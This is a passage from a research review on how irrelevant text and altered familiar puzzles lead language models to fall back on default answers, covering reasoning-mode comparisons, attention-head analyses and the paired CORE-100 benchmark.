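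Distractors that closely resembled the question lowered accuracy and lengthened the reasoning. Longer distractors did not lengthen it, so the extra reasoning was not simply a response to more text. It may have been a check on whether the similar material was relevant. This doesn't prove that the extra reasoning caused the errors, since a confusing distractor could cause both.

The researchers also looked at attention, the mechanism by which a network draws on earlier tokens as it computes the next one. They tested one small model, Qwen3 4B Thinking, on Gema and colleagues' counting questions. The model gave much more attention to the distractor when it answered incorrectly. The distractor may have caused the errors, but a model that has started to write about a distractor will probably attend to it more whether or not it caused the error.

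Distract-Bench, from *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, allows a closer comparison because it pairs models with versions trained to reason. The researchers added a true but irrelevant detail to 506 images. Qwen2.5-VL lost 6.3 percentage points of accuracy, and five reasoning models built on it lost between 8.1 and 12.8. Qwen3-VL lost 1.2 points and its thinking version lost 4.0, a difference of about 14 images. When the researchers degraded the same images with blur, noise and similar effects, the reasoning models held up about as well as the original models, so they seem particularly vulnerable to meaningful distractors.

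GPT-5 mentioned the added detail in 53.4% of its wrong answers and 9.1% of its right ones. The thinking version of Qwen3-VL mentioned the detail slightly less often than the ordinary version in right answers (32.2% against 35.0%) but more often in wrong ones (67.7% against 50.6%). The thinking version may have been better at ignoring the detail when its reasoning went well, but more likely to build on it when its reasoning went badly.

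### Familiar puzzles with thinking switched on

Altered puzzles test the fallback better than irrelevant context does, because a model that uses an irrelevant probability to count fruit is distracted but isn't giving a stock answer. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduced 80 altered puzzles and 84 altered math problems, and tested models with and without long reasoning on them. In a classic problem about breeding rabbits, the number of pairs follows the Fibonacci sequence. In the altered version, the rabbits are permanently infertile, so the number never changes. A model without long reasoning got this right, but a reasoning model treated the literal reading as too trivial, assumed the infertility was temporary, and gave the Fibonacci solution.

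The researchers also used a language model to judge, from the opening paragraphs of each response, whether the responding model had understood the altered conditions. The table shows the results on the puzzles.

| Model | Correct, thinking off | Correct, thinking on | Understood, thinking off | Understood, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3% | 52.8% | 89.3% | 79.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9% | 65.6% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
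| Qwen3 32B | 67.7% | 37.2% | 84.2% | 96.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 64.5% | 38.0% | 86.2% | 97.4% |

With thinking on, Qwen3 32B interpreted the altered conditions correctly more often, but its answers were far less accurate. In the runs where it interpreted them correctly, its accuracy was 38%, compared with 74% with thinking off. The extra reasoning evidently led it away from a condition it had already interpreted correctly. Gemini 2.5 Flash was unaffected, so thinking doesn't always cause this. In another comparison, the reasoning model QwQ 32B scored 38.4%, higher than the 30.2% of the ordinary model it was built on.

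Jang and colleagues measured the share of paragraphs in a model's reasoning that were closer in meaning to the original puzzle's solution than to the altered one's. In wrong answers by reasoning models, this share tended to grow as the reasoning continued. Accuracy held up until the share reached about 40%, then dropped sharply. Below that level, models often reached the right answer even though a good part of their reasoning came from the original puzzle, as o1 did with the chameleon puzzle.

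The researchers then tested Qwen3 32B on original and altered problems from AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition. They cut the model's reasoning short and made it answer.

| Limit on reasoning | Correct, altered AIME | Correct, original AIME |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 72.8% |
| 10,000 tokens | 36.0% | 57.4% |
| 6,000 tokens | 39.7% | 50.0% |
| 2,000 tokens | 51.5% | 28.7% |

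Less reasoning helped with the altered problems but severely hurt performance on the original ones. A user who doesn't know which kind of problem they have can't choose the right reasoning limit in advance. The altered problems may also have been easier, in which case a short limit would have done little harm there. Some errors came from treating alterations as misprints. Hints against this and similar habits, including an assurance that the problem contained no typos, raised accuracy on the altered problems from 29.6% to between 36.0% and 42.7%, which suggests misprints are only part of the explanation.

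The puzzle results come from only ten basic puzzle ideas. Some changes also left a puzzle with several plausible answers, so the researchers asked for the simplest valid solution.

Gema and colleagues found something similar with questions that sound like famous paradoxes. In one, there is a 50.7% chance that two people share a birthday in a room of a given number of people, and the question is how many rooms there are. The answer is one. Responses often began by comparing the question to the birthday paradox and then applied its mathematics. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1 did worse when asked to reason longer.

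Adding distractors to these questions tended to raise accuracy, most clearly for o3. The researchers think this happened because the extra text made the paradox harder to recognize. In the prior-and-evidence account, distractors weaken the evidence against the default, but here they apparently weakened the default. A distractor's effect on an altered puzzle may therefore depend on whether it hides the change or the resemblance to the original.

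### Stating the goal before the answer

If a model's answer depends on what it has already written, having it state the goal first should help. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended driving to the car wash in 20 runs with the bare question. It did so in 6 of 20 runs when the prompt added that the car was parked in the driveway, along with other facts about the user. With the template that contains the "Task" line, which also has headings for the situation, action and result, it did so in 17 of 20.

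The same researcher then tried the template on a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) reports that the model was right in 100 of 100 runs when the template was the main part of a ten-line prompt. When Jo put the template inside the prompt of a working product, an interview coach with more than 60 lines of instructions, the model was right in 0 of 20 runs with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

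A keyword search found that only two of those six correct answers mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash. Five other replies mentioned it without clearly recommending driving. The search may have missed some wordings, but these results suggest that awareness of the reason is neither necessary nor sufficient for a correct answer.

According to Jo, the long prompt made the model answer before it reasoned. In a separate manual test, one reply opened with "walk", worked through the template, explained that the car had to be there, and ended by recommending driving. Jo describes the reasoning after such an early answer as rationalization, but in this reply it corrected the early answer. Someone who read only the first line would still get the wrong answer.

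Besides adding irrelevant text, the long prompt told the model to play a job candidate, lead with specifics and keep most answers to 30 to 60 words. These instructions encourage a quick conclusion and leave little space for four headings. Jo tested no prompts of intermediate length, so the experiment can't separate the effect of length from that of conflicting instructions. Each study used one question and one Claude model, and the second had thinking mode off. The studies illustrate how much the order of reasoning and answer might matter, but they can't show how general the effect is.

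### Has the model already decided?

In a third study, *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) gave Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model, the car-wash question with five different prompts, running each 20 times with thinking on and 20 times with it off. In both modes, the model recommended walking in 85% to 100% of the runs for every prompt. The template that had worked well on Claude failed in every run.

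Thinking reduced errors very little when the model had a limit of 4,096 tokens. It had seemed to help more with a limit of 1,024, where error rates were as low as 45%, but Jo read the responses and found that 31 had run out of tokens before reaching an answer, so the scoring had not counted them as wrong. In one typical run, the model briefly considered that the car might already be parked near the car wash, then moved on without working out where the car was.

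Jo used an activation oracle, a second model trained to answer questions about a network's internal activity, to check whether the model was leaning toward "walk" before it answered. Just before the answer appeared, the oracle reported "walk" in 15 of 22 selected runs, compared with 4 of 23 readings on unrelated text. It reported "walk" in 5 of the 6 selected runs where the model went on to recommend driving, so an early leaning toward the default does not always decide the answer.

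These readings depend heavily on how the question to the oracle is worded. When Jo tested the oracle on text where the model was already writing "walk", it identified the answer in 11 of 16 cases if the question named both options, but in only 2 of 16 if it was open-ended.

A compulsory check may not help much if the model doesn't use the result. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* compared three instructions for avoiding impossible tasks. An open-ended request to verify that the task was feasible worked best, and requiring the model to state a verdict on feasibility before continuing worked least well. The researchers suspect that models sometimes wrote a perfunctory verdict and then ignored it.

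### Which failures persist in newer models?

Some of the simpler failures are less severe in newer models. The template that worked 85% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked every time on its successor. GPT-5 lost 3.6 points on Distract-Bench, compared with 7.5 for GPT-4o. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on the altered riddles with thinking mode off, so long reasoning doesn't explain its success. The direct comparisons of thinking on and off are less current. Jang and colleagues tested models from 2025, and Jo's later study tested a small model.

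In late 2026, models still often failed to act on a correct line of reasoning. *TuringSpace* (November 2026) tested models on interactive visual puzzles like those websites use to block automated programs. It examined the full reasoning of open-weight models that reason at particular length. Once these models formed a wrong belief, they rarely abandoned it, and more than four-fifths of their reasoning built on it. They often justified the belief with assumptions about how such puzzles usually work, though nothing on the screen supported those assumptions.

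Even when a model worked out the correct solution, it usually returned to its first answer. In one puzzle about where a falling block would land, the model computed the right cell and stated it as its conclusion. Then, unsure how far the block would fall, it submitted the cell it had chosen at the start.

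## What happens inside the network when irrelevant text changes the answer?

When a model works out the right solution and then submits a different one, readers can learn little from its written reasoning about where the submitted answer came from. With open-weight models, researchers can look at the numbers the network computes along the way, change some of them and see whether the answer changes. Most of these experiments use fairly small models and questions with very short answers, such as the name of a capital city.

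### Attention heads, the residual stream and activation replacement

For each token in the context, a model keeps a long list of numbers known as the residual stream, and each layer of the network adds to it. If $h^{(l)}$ is a token's list after layer $l$, then

$$h^{(l)} = h^{(l-1)} + a^{(l)} + m^{(l)}$$

Here $m^{(l)}$ comes from an MLP, a block of artificial neurons that works on each token separately, and $a^{(l)}$ comes from attention, which brings in information from other tokens. Each layer has many attention heads (Llama 3.1 8B has 32 in each of its 32 layers), and each head adds a weighted mixture of information from the current token and earlier ones. A head's weights add up to 1, so more weight on one part of the prompt means less on the rest.

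The model computes the logits for the next token from the residual stream at the last position. In the prompt "The capital of Germany is", any information that favors "Berlin" must therefore have reached the position of "is".

Activation replacement, or patching, tests whether a particular part of this computation matters. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives an example with two prompts, one beginning "the linguist will see the student" and the other "the actor will see the student". Both continue "the student will be seen by the". Researchers copy the numbers at one layer and token from the linguist run into the actor run. If the model then answers "linguist", those numbers carried the information that determined its answer. Patching gives stronger evidence than a classifier that detects the linguist in the network's activity, because a network can contain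 information it doesn't use.

### Why "Computers are useful" counts against "Berlin"

In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied how irrelevant text weakens a correct answer in five open-weight models. The table shows how different openings change the logit of "Berlin" in their main example.

| Text before "The capital of Germany is" | Change in the logit of "Berlin" |
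|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Calculator. | −0.2 |
| Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |

A fall of 1.1 in the logit for "Berlin" cuts its odds to a third against any word whose logit stays the same. But other logits may fall too, and only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. Across all the factual questions, a short unrelated statement lowered the correct answer's logit in Llama 3.1 8B by 1.45, but its lead over the strongest competitor by only 0.28. An unrelated paragraph of about 100 tokens lowered them by 1.88 and 1.20. In Qwen2.5 7B, the short statement raised both the logit and the lead. The damage from a single sentence is therefore smaller and less consistent than the "Berlin" example suggests.

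The researchers first checked whether an irrelevant sentence made the models add less information about Germany. The MLPs added practically the same amount of associated information to the residual stream at the word "Germany" with or without the irrelevant sentence in front. They also added information associated with computers at the word "Computers".

Some attention heads then copy words from the irrelevant sentence to the last position, which Kukreja and colleagues call parroting. To confirm this, they held the attention weights fixed and replaced the information at one word's position with information from a different word. The heads' output shifted toward the new word.

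Other heads, in the middle layers, put 19% to 27% of their attention on a correct answer stated in the prompt, but only about 1% on unrelated filler. These heads evidently distinguish relevant from irrelevant text, yet the correct answer still lost support.

To find out where, the researchers scored every head by multiplying its attention to the irrelevant text by the drop in its direct support for the correct answer. If $a_i$ is the attention on question $i$, and $c_i$ and $c_i'$ are the head's support without and with the irrelevant text, the score over $N$ questions is

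$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i \max(0,\; c_i - c_i')$$

They call the highest-scoring heads intrusion heads. By definition, these heads support the correct answer less when the irrelevant text is present, so the useful finding is where that drop comes from. A head's output is a sum, $P + U$, where $P$ comes from the irrelevant text and $U$ from everything else. $P$ promoted words such as "Computers" but had almost no direct effect on the correct answer, "Berlin". Almost all of the drop came from $U$, mainly because the question contributed less. In GPT-2 XL, the heads' measured support for the correct answer fell by 2.95, and $P$ accounted for only 0.04 of that.

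Competition for attention can't be the whole explanation. The intrusion heads' attention to the irrelevant text rose by 9 to 25 percentage points, depending on the model. In Llama, almost all of this attention had previously gone to a marker at the start of the input, so attention to the question barely changed.

### Recovering the lost accuracy

Kukreja and colleagues then blocked the intrusion heads from attending to the added context when computing the next token. If a head gave a share $a$ of its attention to that context, masking it changes the head's output from $P + U$ to

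$$\frac{U}{1-a}$$

Masking the context removes the copied words and strengthens the contribution of the remaining text. For example, a head that gave the context a quarter of its attention would now contribute a third more from the question.

They used factual questions to pick about ten heads in each model, roughly 1% of the total, and left out heads that retrieve answers from helpful text. On four other benchmarks, masking these heads recovered 57% of the accuracy lost to distractors, with averages from 48.5% to 63.3%. On GSM-IC, the arithmetic problems with one added sentence, Llama's accuracy fell from 64% to 47% when the sentence was added, and masking raised it to 59%. Masking twenty heads, including some that retrieve useful information, recovered only 30.5% of the loss on average.

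The ten heads clearly contribute to distraction, since blocking them helps on tasks the researchers didn't use to choose them, but they may not do so in the way the "Berlin" example suggests. On the factual questions, a similar mask hardly changed Llama's probability of the correct answer after short irrelevant text, and slightly lowered it after long text. Blocking the heads may therefore improve arithmetic for some reason other than restoring a weakened fact.

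The mask also can't distinguish irrelevant text from helpful text. When the prompt contained both a helpful sentence and an irrelevant one, masking all the added text made the correct answer less likely in three of the five models.

Another intervention recovered 97.6% of the lost accuracy. The researchers ran each question without the distractor, then copied the entire residual stream at the last position into the run with the distractor, and repeated this for every token the model wrote. This is useful for diagnosis but not as a remedy, because anyone who can run the question without the distractor can use the answer from that run.

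The figure is also less surprising than it looks because, in Llama, the researchers made the replacement at layer 30 of 32, when the network had almost finished computing the next token. Inserting a nearly finished answer should restore most of the accuracy wherever the damage arose. The result shows that the damage was present at the last position late in the network, but not what caused it.

### When distraction weakens a memory

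The prompt doesn't supply the answer "Berlin", so the model has to recall it from training, and irrelevant text made that recall less likely. This complicates the idea that distraction lets a default answer win by weakening the evidence in the question.

The weakened contribution from the question fits the first half of that idea. But recall also depends on the question. The model must use the word "Germany" to recall "Berlin" and not "Paris", so weakening the influence of "Germany" can weaken recall too. A famous riddle may be different because many of its words point to the same solution. Distraction could then weaken the influence of the one changed word while leaving plenty of cues for the old answer. It could also weaken those cues, as seemed to happen when Gema and colleagues added distractors to questions resembling famous paradoxes and the questions became easier.

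If the influence of "Germany" weakened enough, a model might fall back on a base-rate answer, meaning a capital that texts mention often, such as London or Paris. Kukreja and colleagues measured support only for the correct answer and for words from the distractor, so their results can't show whether this happens.

### Words in the prompt become more likely

Irrelevant text also makes a model more likely to output the words it contains. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, call this contextual entrainment. They found that a model gives a higher logit to any token that has already appeared in the prompt, even a random one such as "Promotion". This often multiplied the token's probability by 10 to 100, although most of these tokens started below one in a thousand.

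False statements had a stronger effect than true ones. When the question was about Greece, "Japan is in Africa" raised "Africa" as an answer more than "Japan is in Asia" raised "Asia". The correct answer's logit usually fell slightly after irrelevant or random text, but related text could raise it. For example, Llama 3.1 8B completed "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with words such as "love" and "football", but it favored "Spanish" after a sentence saying that Russia's primary language is Russian.

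Niu and colleagues searched for a small set of attention heads that, when switched off, would widen the gap between the correct answer and the distracting word. For questions about capitals, the set they found contained 36 of Llama's 1,024 heads. In the table, a larger gap means a stronger preference for the correct capital.

| Condition | Gap between the two logits | Average rank of the distracting word |
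|---|---|---|
| No added context | 10.8 | 1,757 |
| Distracting context | 7.7 | 38 |
| Distracting context, 36 heads off | 13.2 | 1,290 |

The correct capital ranked first on average in all three conditions, so entrainment made the wrong word much more likely but usually didn't change the answer. Switching off the heads made the gap between the two words larger than it had been without any distraction. The procedure may have done more than undo entrainment, which would be expected because it searched for the largest possible gap.

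None of the top 20 intrusion heads in Llama were among these 36 heads, but two random sets of those sizes would have no heads in common about half the time. The result therefore shows that the two groups are different, but it doesn't show that their separation is more than chance.

Niu and colleagues found different heads for different kinds of facts. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, found one set, 2% to 4% of the heads, shared across kinds of facts. In their tests of whole sentences, larger models were less likely to favor a sentence from the prompt, but the prompt affected their other responses more. Larger models may therefore copy less without being less affected by distractors.

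Entrainment plausibly explains why the number in an irrelevant sentence ends up in a calculation. It explains fallback less well, because a stock answer often contains words that aren't in the prompt. In the car-wash question, "walk" and "drive" both appear, so entrainment should promote both.

### A memorized capital or the one in the prompt?

A test that sets a memorized answer against one in the prompt makes the default easy to identify. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". A model can answer "Warsaw" from memory or "London" from the prompt. Larger models tended to rely more on memory. (Some small models had no memory to rely on, since they didn't know the answers to certain kinds of questions even without a false statement.)

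The researchers also inserted an unrelated passage about plant cells between the statement and the question. If distraction weakens the evidence and lets the default win, the passage should make "Warsaw" more likely. It did in many Qwen3 and Ministral 3 models, where the share of answers taken from the prompt fell by up to 28 percentage points for Qwen3 and 39 for Ministral 3. But in Pythia 2.8B, adding about 128 tokens of the passage raised that share from 29% to 93%, and the share also rose in a few Qwen3 and Ministral 3 models.

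This is one of the closest available tests of the prior-and-evidence account, and the result depends on both the model and the content of the added text. True statements about other countries' capitals made the Pythia models less likely to answer from the prompt, even at sizes where the biology passage made them more likely to.

The wording of the question had an even larger effect. Fouilhé and colleagues report that it could change a model's reliance on memory by up to 95 percentage points, though their abstract gives 80. Qwen3 14B, for example, behaved very differently when the question became "Of course, the capital of Poland is". A preference for memory measured with one prompt therefore doesn't reliably predict what the same model will do with another.

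To see at which layer the preference appeared, they converted the residual stream at each layer into probabilities, as if that layer were the last. The two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the network, but earlier layers may already encode the decision in a form that this method doesn't detect.

### Neurons that adjust for common words

The prior-and-evidence account would be more convincing if researchers could find a part of the network that supplies the prior. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found something related in Pythia 410M. When this model was less certain, its predictions were closer to the overall frequencies of tokens in its training text, regardless of context. The researchers measured the distance between the two distributions as

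$$D = \sum_w P_{\text{freq}}(w)\log\frac{P_{\text{freq}}(w)}{P_{\text{model}}(w)}$$

where $P_{\text{freq}}(w)$ is the overall frequency of token $w$ and $P_{\text{model}}(w)$ is the probability the model gives it. $D$ is zero when the distributions are identical. They found neurons in the last layer that changed this distance by raising or lowering each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency.

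The neuron they studied most closely moved predictions toward the overall word frequencies by suppressing common words and promoting rare ones. On average, the model had been predicting common words more often than their frequencies justified, and the neuron corrected this bias.

A neuron that tracks overall word frequency can't supply the default answer to the car wash question, because "walk" is a common answer to questions about short trips but not a particularly common word. The study also didn't test whether distractors activate these neurons.

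### A direction for recall and reasoning

Other researchers have looked for a more general switch between recall and reasoning. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared questions that call for reasoning, such as arithmetic problems, with questions that call for remembered facts. At each layer they computed

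$$r = \bar{h}_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar{h}_{\text{memory}}$$

where each $\bar{h}$ is the average residual stream at the last token for one group of questions. They could then add a multiple of $r$ to push a model toward reasoning, or subtract one to push it toward recall.

Pushing Llama 3 8B toward reasoning raised its score on the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K from 49.0% to 53.1%. Pushing it toward recall raised its score on factual questions from 33.4% to 35.6%. The researchers chose the direction for each dataset and tuned the strength of the push on separate questions, so the method depends on knowing in advance whether a question calls for reasoning or recall.

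In another experiment, pushing four models toward recall lowered their scores more on GSM8K problems with new numbers than on the published problems. A slight push even raised their scores on the published ones. Hong and colleagues suggest that the models had seen GSM8K in training and solved some of it from memory. If so, the push made them rely more on remembered answers, which were right for the published problems.

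However, the direction may mainly represent the type of question. Nabi (2026) tested the idea in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, using Qwen3 0.6B and 400 questions. A single direction separated mathematical questions from factual ones almost perfectly, but a classifier that used only the words in the questions also separated them with 96% accuracy. The direction also differed by about 63 degrees on average between the original model and a version trained further by reinforcement learning.

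Neither study compared cases where a model falls back on its default answer to an altered puzzle with cases where it works out the same puzzle. That would be a better test because the type of question would be identical, so a difference along this direction would be stronger evidence of how the model reached its answer.

### Memorized phrases in written reasoning

Memorization can also affect individual words within a chain of reasoning. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, measured this with a method called STIM. They used OLMo 2 13B, whose training text is public and searchable. For each token the model wrote, they took the 20 most probable candidates and scored local memorization by how closely the candidates' probabilities tracked how often each had followed the preceding words in training. Two other scores measure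 how often the candidates occurred together with influential words in the question or in the model's earlier output.

In one case, the model had to count how often the fruit "pitanga" appeared in a list. It went through the list item by item and then wrote the wrong total, "appearing 5 times". The local score for "5" was 0.81, while the score based on the question was 0.03. This suggests that a familiar phrase influenced the total more than the list did.

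Across four tasks, in ordinary and unusual versions, the local score was the highest of the three for 44% to 67% of the wrong tokens. Correct steps had higher memorization scores than incorrect ones on ordinary problems, but lower scores on unusual versions, such as arithmetic in base 2. Reliance on familiar sequences could explain both results, since those sequences are more likely to be right when the problem is familiar.

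However, the scores are only correlations. Training rewards a model for giving high probability to common continuations, so even a well-reasoned answer could have a high score. Even the highest of three scores may be low. The experiment also added no irrelevant text, so it provides evidence about fallback during reasoning but doesn't test whether distraction causes it.

### How to test whether the goal reached the answer

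None of these experiments follows a goal representation through the network to the output. For the car wash, a test could compare two questions about the same place 50 meters away. In one, the person wants to wash their car, and in the other they want to buy a gift card. The car has to be there only for the wash. Both questions can mention the car, which makes it harder for the word itself to explain a difference. The test would have four steps:

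1. Find activity that differs between the two goals across many wordings. Check it on new errands to make sure that it doesn't just track the word "wash".
2. Copy this activity from the car-wash run into the gift-card run, and measure the change in the log-odds of walking, $s$.
3. Repeat the replacement while letting the copied activity affect only selected heads. This would show which route, if any, connects the goal to the answer.
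4. Run the same replacement on prompts where the model reliably answers correctly for both goals. If it has an effect there but not during a fallback, a faulty method is a less likely explanation for the missing effect.

The basic measurement in the second step is

$$E = s(\text{gift card, with the car-wash goal copied in}) - s(\text{gift card})$$

If the goal guides the answer, $E$ should be strongly negative. A value near zero, together with a clear effect in the fourth step, would suggest the route was inactive but wouldn't prove it, because the network might also represent the goal somewhere the researchers hadn't looked.

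The route could also be active but too weak to change the answer from "walk", in which case $E$ would be negative. Some of the shift toward driving in the distance experiment may have come from the goal in this way.

Removing the goal representation as well as swapping it would help distinguish two kinds of unguided answer. If removing it changes the answer but swapping in another goal does not, "walk" depends on the model having some goal, but hardly on which one. This would resemble Davidson's climber, whose desire caused his hand to open without guiding the movement. If neither change affects the answer, its match with the goal looks more like a coincidence.

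Researchers have already used the main techniques. To test whether parroting heads affect the intrusion heads, Kukreja and colleagues replaced only what the parroting heads contributed to where the intrusion heads attend. The probability of the correct answer hardly changed, so that route wasn't responsible. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) traced how a rhyme influences a later line of verse. In one example, the researchers replaced the activity at a line's last word, "dark", with activity from "night", and the model then ended the next line with "light". This worked in Qwen3 models with 4 billion or more parameters, but had little effect in the two smaller ones. A rhyme is much simpler than the purpose of an errand, but the experiment shows that researchers can change an early target and measure the effect on later output.

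Li and colleagues, who detected the car-wash constraint in two models' activity, come closest to the missing experiment. Their repair test copies activity from a prompt that states the constraint into one that doesn't. This should correct the answer without changing answers to matching questions that lack the constraint. They conclude that the models represent the constraint but don't use it in the decision.

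That conclusion is plausible, but the repair could also fail because the researchers copied the wrong activity or put it in the wrong place. Even a successful repair would be ambiguous, because activity copied from a prompt that states the constraint may already encode the answer "drive" as well as the reason for it. Nobody appears to have published a test that swaps only the goal and compares the goal's path through the network to the output when the model falls back on its default with that path when the goal guides the answer.

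## When is a right answer only the default?

A model that answered "drive" to every question about walking or driving would pass the car-wash test without considering that the car has to be at the car wash. It would fail only on questions where walking is right, and a test made up entirely of questions like the car wash has none. Anyone can check whether a right answer depends on that constraint by removing it and asking again, which doesn't require access to the network.

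The Heuristic Override Benchmark made a first attempt at this with 141 rewrites of its basic scenarios that remove the constraint, such as a trip to the car wash to pick up a gift card. Average accuracy was 84.2% with the constraint and 73.9% without it, so some of the right answers may have come from a habit of choosing the cautious option. But the two versions also differed in other ways that could have affected the answers, including an average difference in length of about ten words.

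### Pairs that differ by one fact

*The Model Says Walk* introduced CORE-100 to remove these differences. Each of its 100 everyday scenarios offers a choice between the constrained action, which a hidden constraint requires, such as driving to the car wash, and the tempting one, such as walking. A small edit then removes the constraint and reverses the right choice. In one pair, the edit replaces a couch with a lamp, which a person can carry by hand. The two versions of a scenario differ in length by at most two words.

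Claude drafted the scenarios, but people decided the right answers. Five raters judged each version, and a scenario qualified only if at least four agreed on the better action. Two auditors also had to agree that only the intended fact had changed. The researchers kept 100 of 141 candidates. They rejected one because it assumed a jewelry store wouldn't replace a watch battery, when many do.

Ten models answered each version seven times, choosing between options labeled A and B. Let $p_A$ be the rate at which a model chooses the constrained action when the constraint applies, and $p_R$ the rate when the edit has removed it. Selectivity is the difference:

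$$S = p_A - p_R$$

A perfect model scores 1. A model that always drives scores $1 - 1 = 0$, and so does one that always walks. Paired accuracy is the average accuracy over the two versions:

$$\frac{p_A + (1-p_R)}{2} = \frac{1+S}{2}$$

On this scale, a model that always drives scores 50%. An ordinary test of hidden constraints measures only $p_A$, which differs from paired accuracy by

$$p_A - \frac{1+S}{2} = \frac{p_R - (1-p_A)}{2}$$

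The ordinary score is therefore too high for any model that applies constraints that aren't there more often than it misses real ones, as all ten models did. The last column of the table counts the scenarios in which a model's most common answer was right in both versions.

| Model | $p_A$ | $p_R$ | Selectivity | Paired accuracy | Both versions right, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 0.938 | 88 |
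| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 | 0.921 | 84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 | 0.913 | 82 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 0.908 | 81 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.795 | 0.897 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.714 | 0.857 | 71 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.653 | 0.826 | 64 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.637 | 0.819 | 66 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 0.805 | 63 |
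| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 0.705 | 41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 | 0.933 | |

Claude Opus 4.6 chose the constrained action every time the constraint applied, so an ordinary test would have given it a perfect score. It also chose that action 18% of the time when the constraint was gone. Its selectivity is 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82, and its paired accuracy is 1.82 ÷ 2 = 0.91. GPT-5.4's selectivity is 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61, and its paired accuracy is about 0.81.

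A model that ignores the constraint completely gets 0.50, so that 0.81 is less impressive than it sounds. GPT-5.4 usually gave the right answer in 92 scenarios when the constraint applied. In 29 of those 92, almost a third, it usually gave the same answer after the edit removed the constraint, even though that answer was now wrong. The share was 19 out of 100 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 39 out of 80 for Llama 4 Scout. Random guessing can't explain this, because a guesser would often give the two answers the wrong way round, and that happened in only one scenario for one model.

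Paired scoring also changed the ranking. Claude Opus 4.6 came first on the questions with the constraint but fourth on paired accuracy. DeepSeek R1 rose from fifth to second, while GPT-5.4 fell from seventh to ninth. The changes near the top mean little by themselves, because the first five models are within about four percentage points of one another and their margins of error overlap. GPT-5.4 trails the leaders by much more than four points.

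Only DeepSeek V4 Pro was more selective than the human raters. The comparison favors the humans, because the researchers kept only scenarios that most raters had agreed on. Even so, the raters' figure is within the margin of error for each of the top four models. CORE-100 is good evidence that GPT-5.4 and Llama 4 Scout are less selective than people, but it isn't good evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 is less selective.

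Not all the models default to the cautious option. Averaged over the ten models, $p_R$ was between 0.19 and 0.28 for every type of constraint. Most of the missed constraints were in the 16 car-wash scenarios, where the models missed the constraint 27% of the time, compared with 8% or less for the other types. Some models err in both directions. GPT-OSS 120B, for example, usually chose the constrained action in both versions of 19 scenarios and the tempting action in both versions of 14.

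### What one irrelevant clause does

CORE-100 also has two longer versions of each question in which the constraint applies. One states the obstacle, for example that "the couch is far too heavy to carry". The other puts an irrelevant clause of similar length in the same place, in this case that the couch has a light gray fabric cover. Comparing the two separates the effect of stating the obstacle from the effect of adding words.

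Stating the obstacle helped most for the models that had missed the most constraints. Llama 4 Scout was right 16 percentage points more often with the obstacle stated than with the irrelevant clause. The difference was 12 points for GPT-OSS 120B, 11 for Qwen3 32B, and at most 7 for the other models.

The irrelevant clause by itself changed accuracy by no more than 2.3 points for any model. This bears directly on whether distraction makes a default answer more likely, because there are only two options and every error is the tempting action. In the arithmetic experiments, default answers couldn't be identified among the errors. Llama 4 Scout's accuracy changed by 0.1 points, although it missed 20% of the constraints without the extra clause and had plenty of room to get worse.

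However, a remark about a fabric cover is a weak distractor, and several of the models were already almost always right. The researchers also added the clause only where the constraint applied. Testing the prior-and-evidence account would require adding the same clause to the lamp version.

### Prompts that seem to help

A prompt can raise a model's score on constraint questions just by making it generally more cautious. *The Model Says Walk* therefore tested three prompts on both versions of each scenario, using GPT-OSS 120B, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek R1. The first prompt told the model to think step by step, the second to list the conditions needed to achieve the goal, and the third to break the goal into the steps or resources it required.

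This gave twelve combinations of prompt and model. Only one improvement in selectivity remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, a 0.04 increase for DeepSeek R1 from breaking down the goal. The estimated effect was negative in six of the twelve combinations. Listing the conditions left GPT-5.4's $p_A$ almost unchanged (up 0.004) but raised its $p_R$ by 0.049, so the model applied absent constraints more often, a harm that an ordinary test would have missed.

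On the Heuristic Override Benchmark, the same prompt had raised GPT-5.4's overall score from 65.8% to 74.8% and Llama 4 Scout's from 51.2% to 57.8%. The score is the share of questions that a model got right in all ten runs. But all of Llama's gain came from questions without a constraint. On questions with one, which the prompt was supposed to help with, its score fell from 66.9% to 57.0%.

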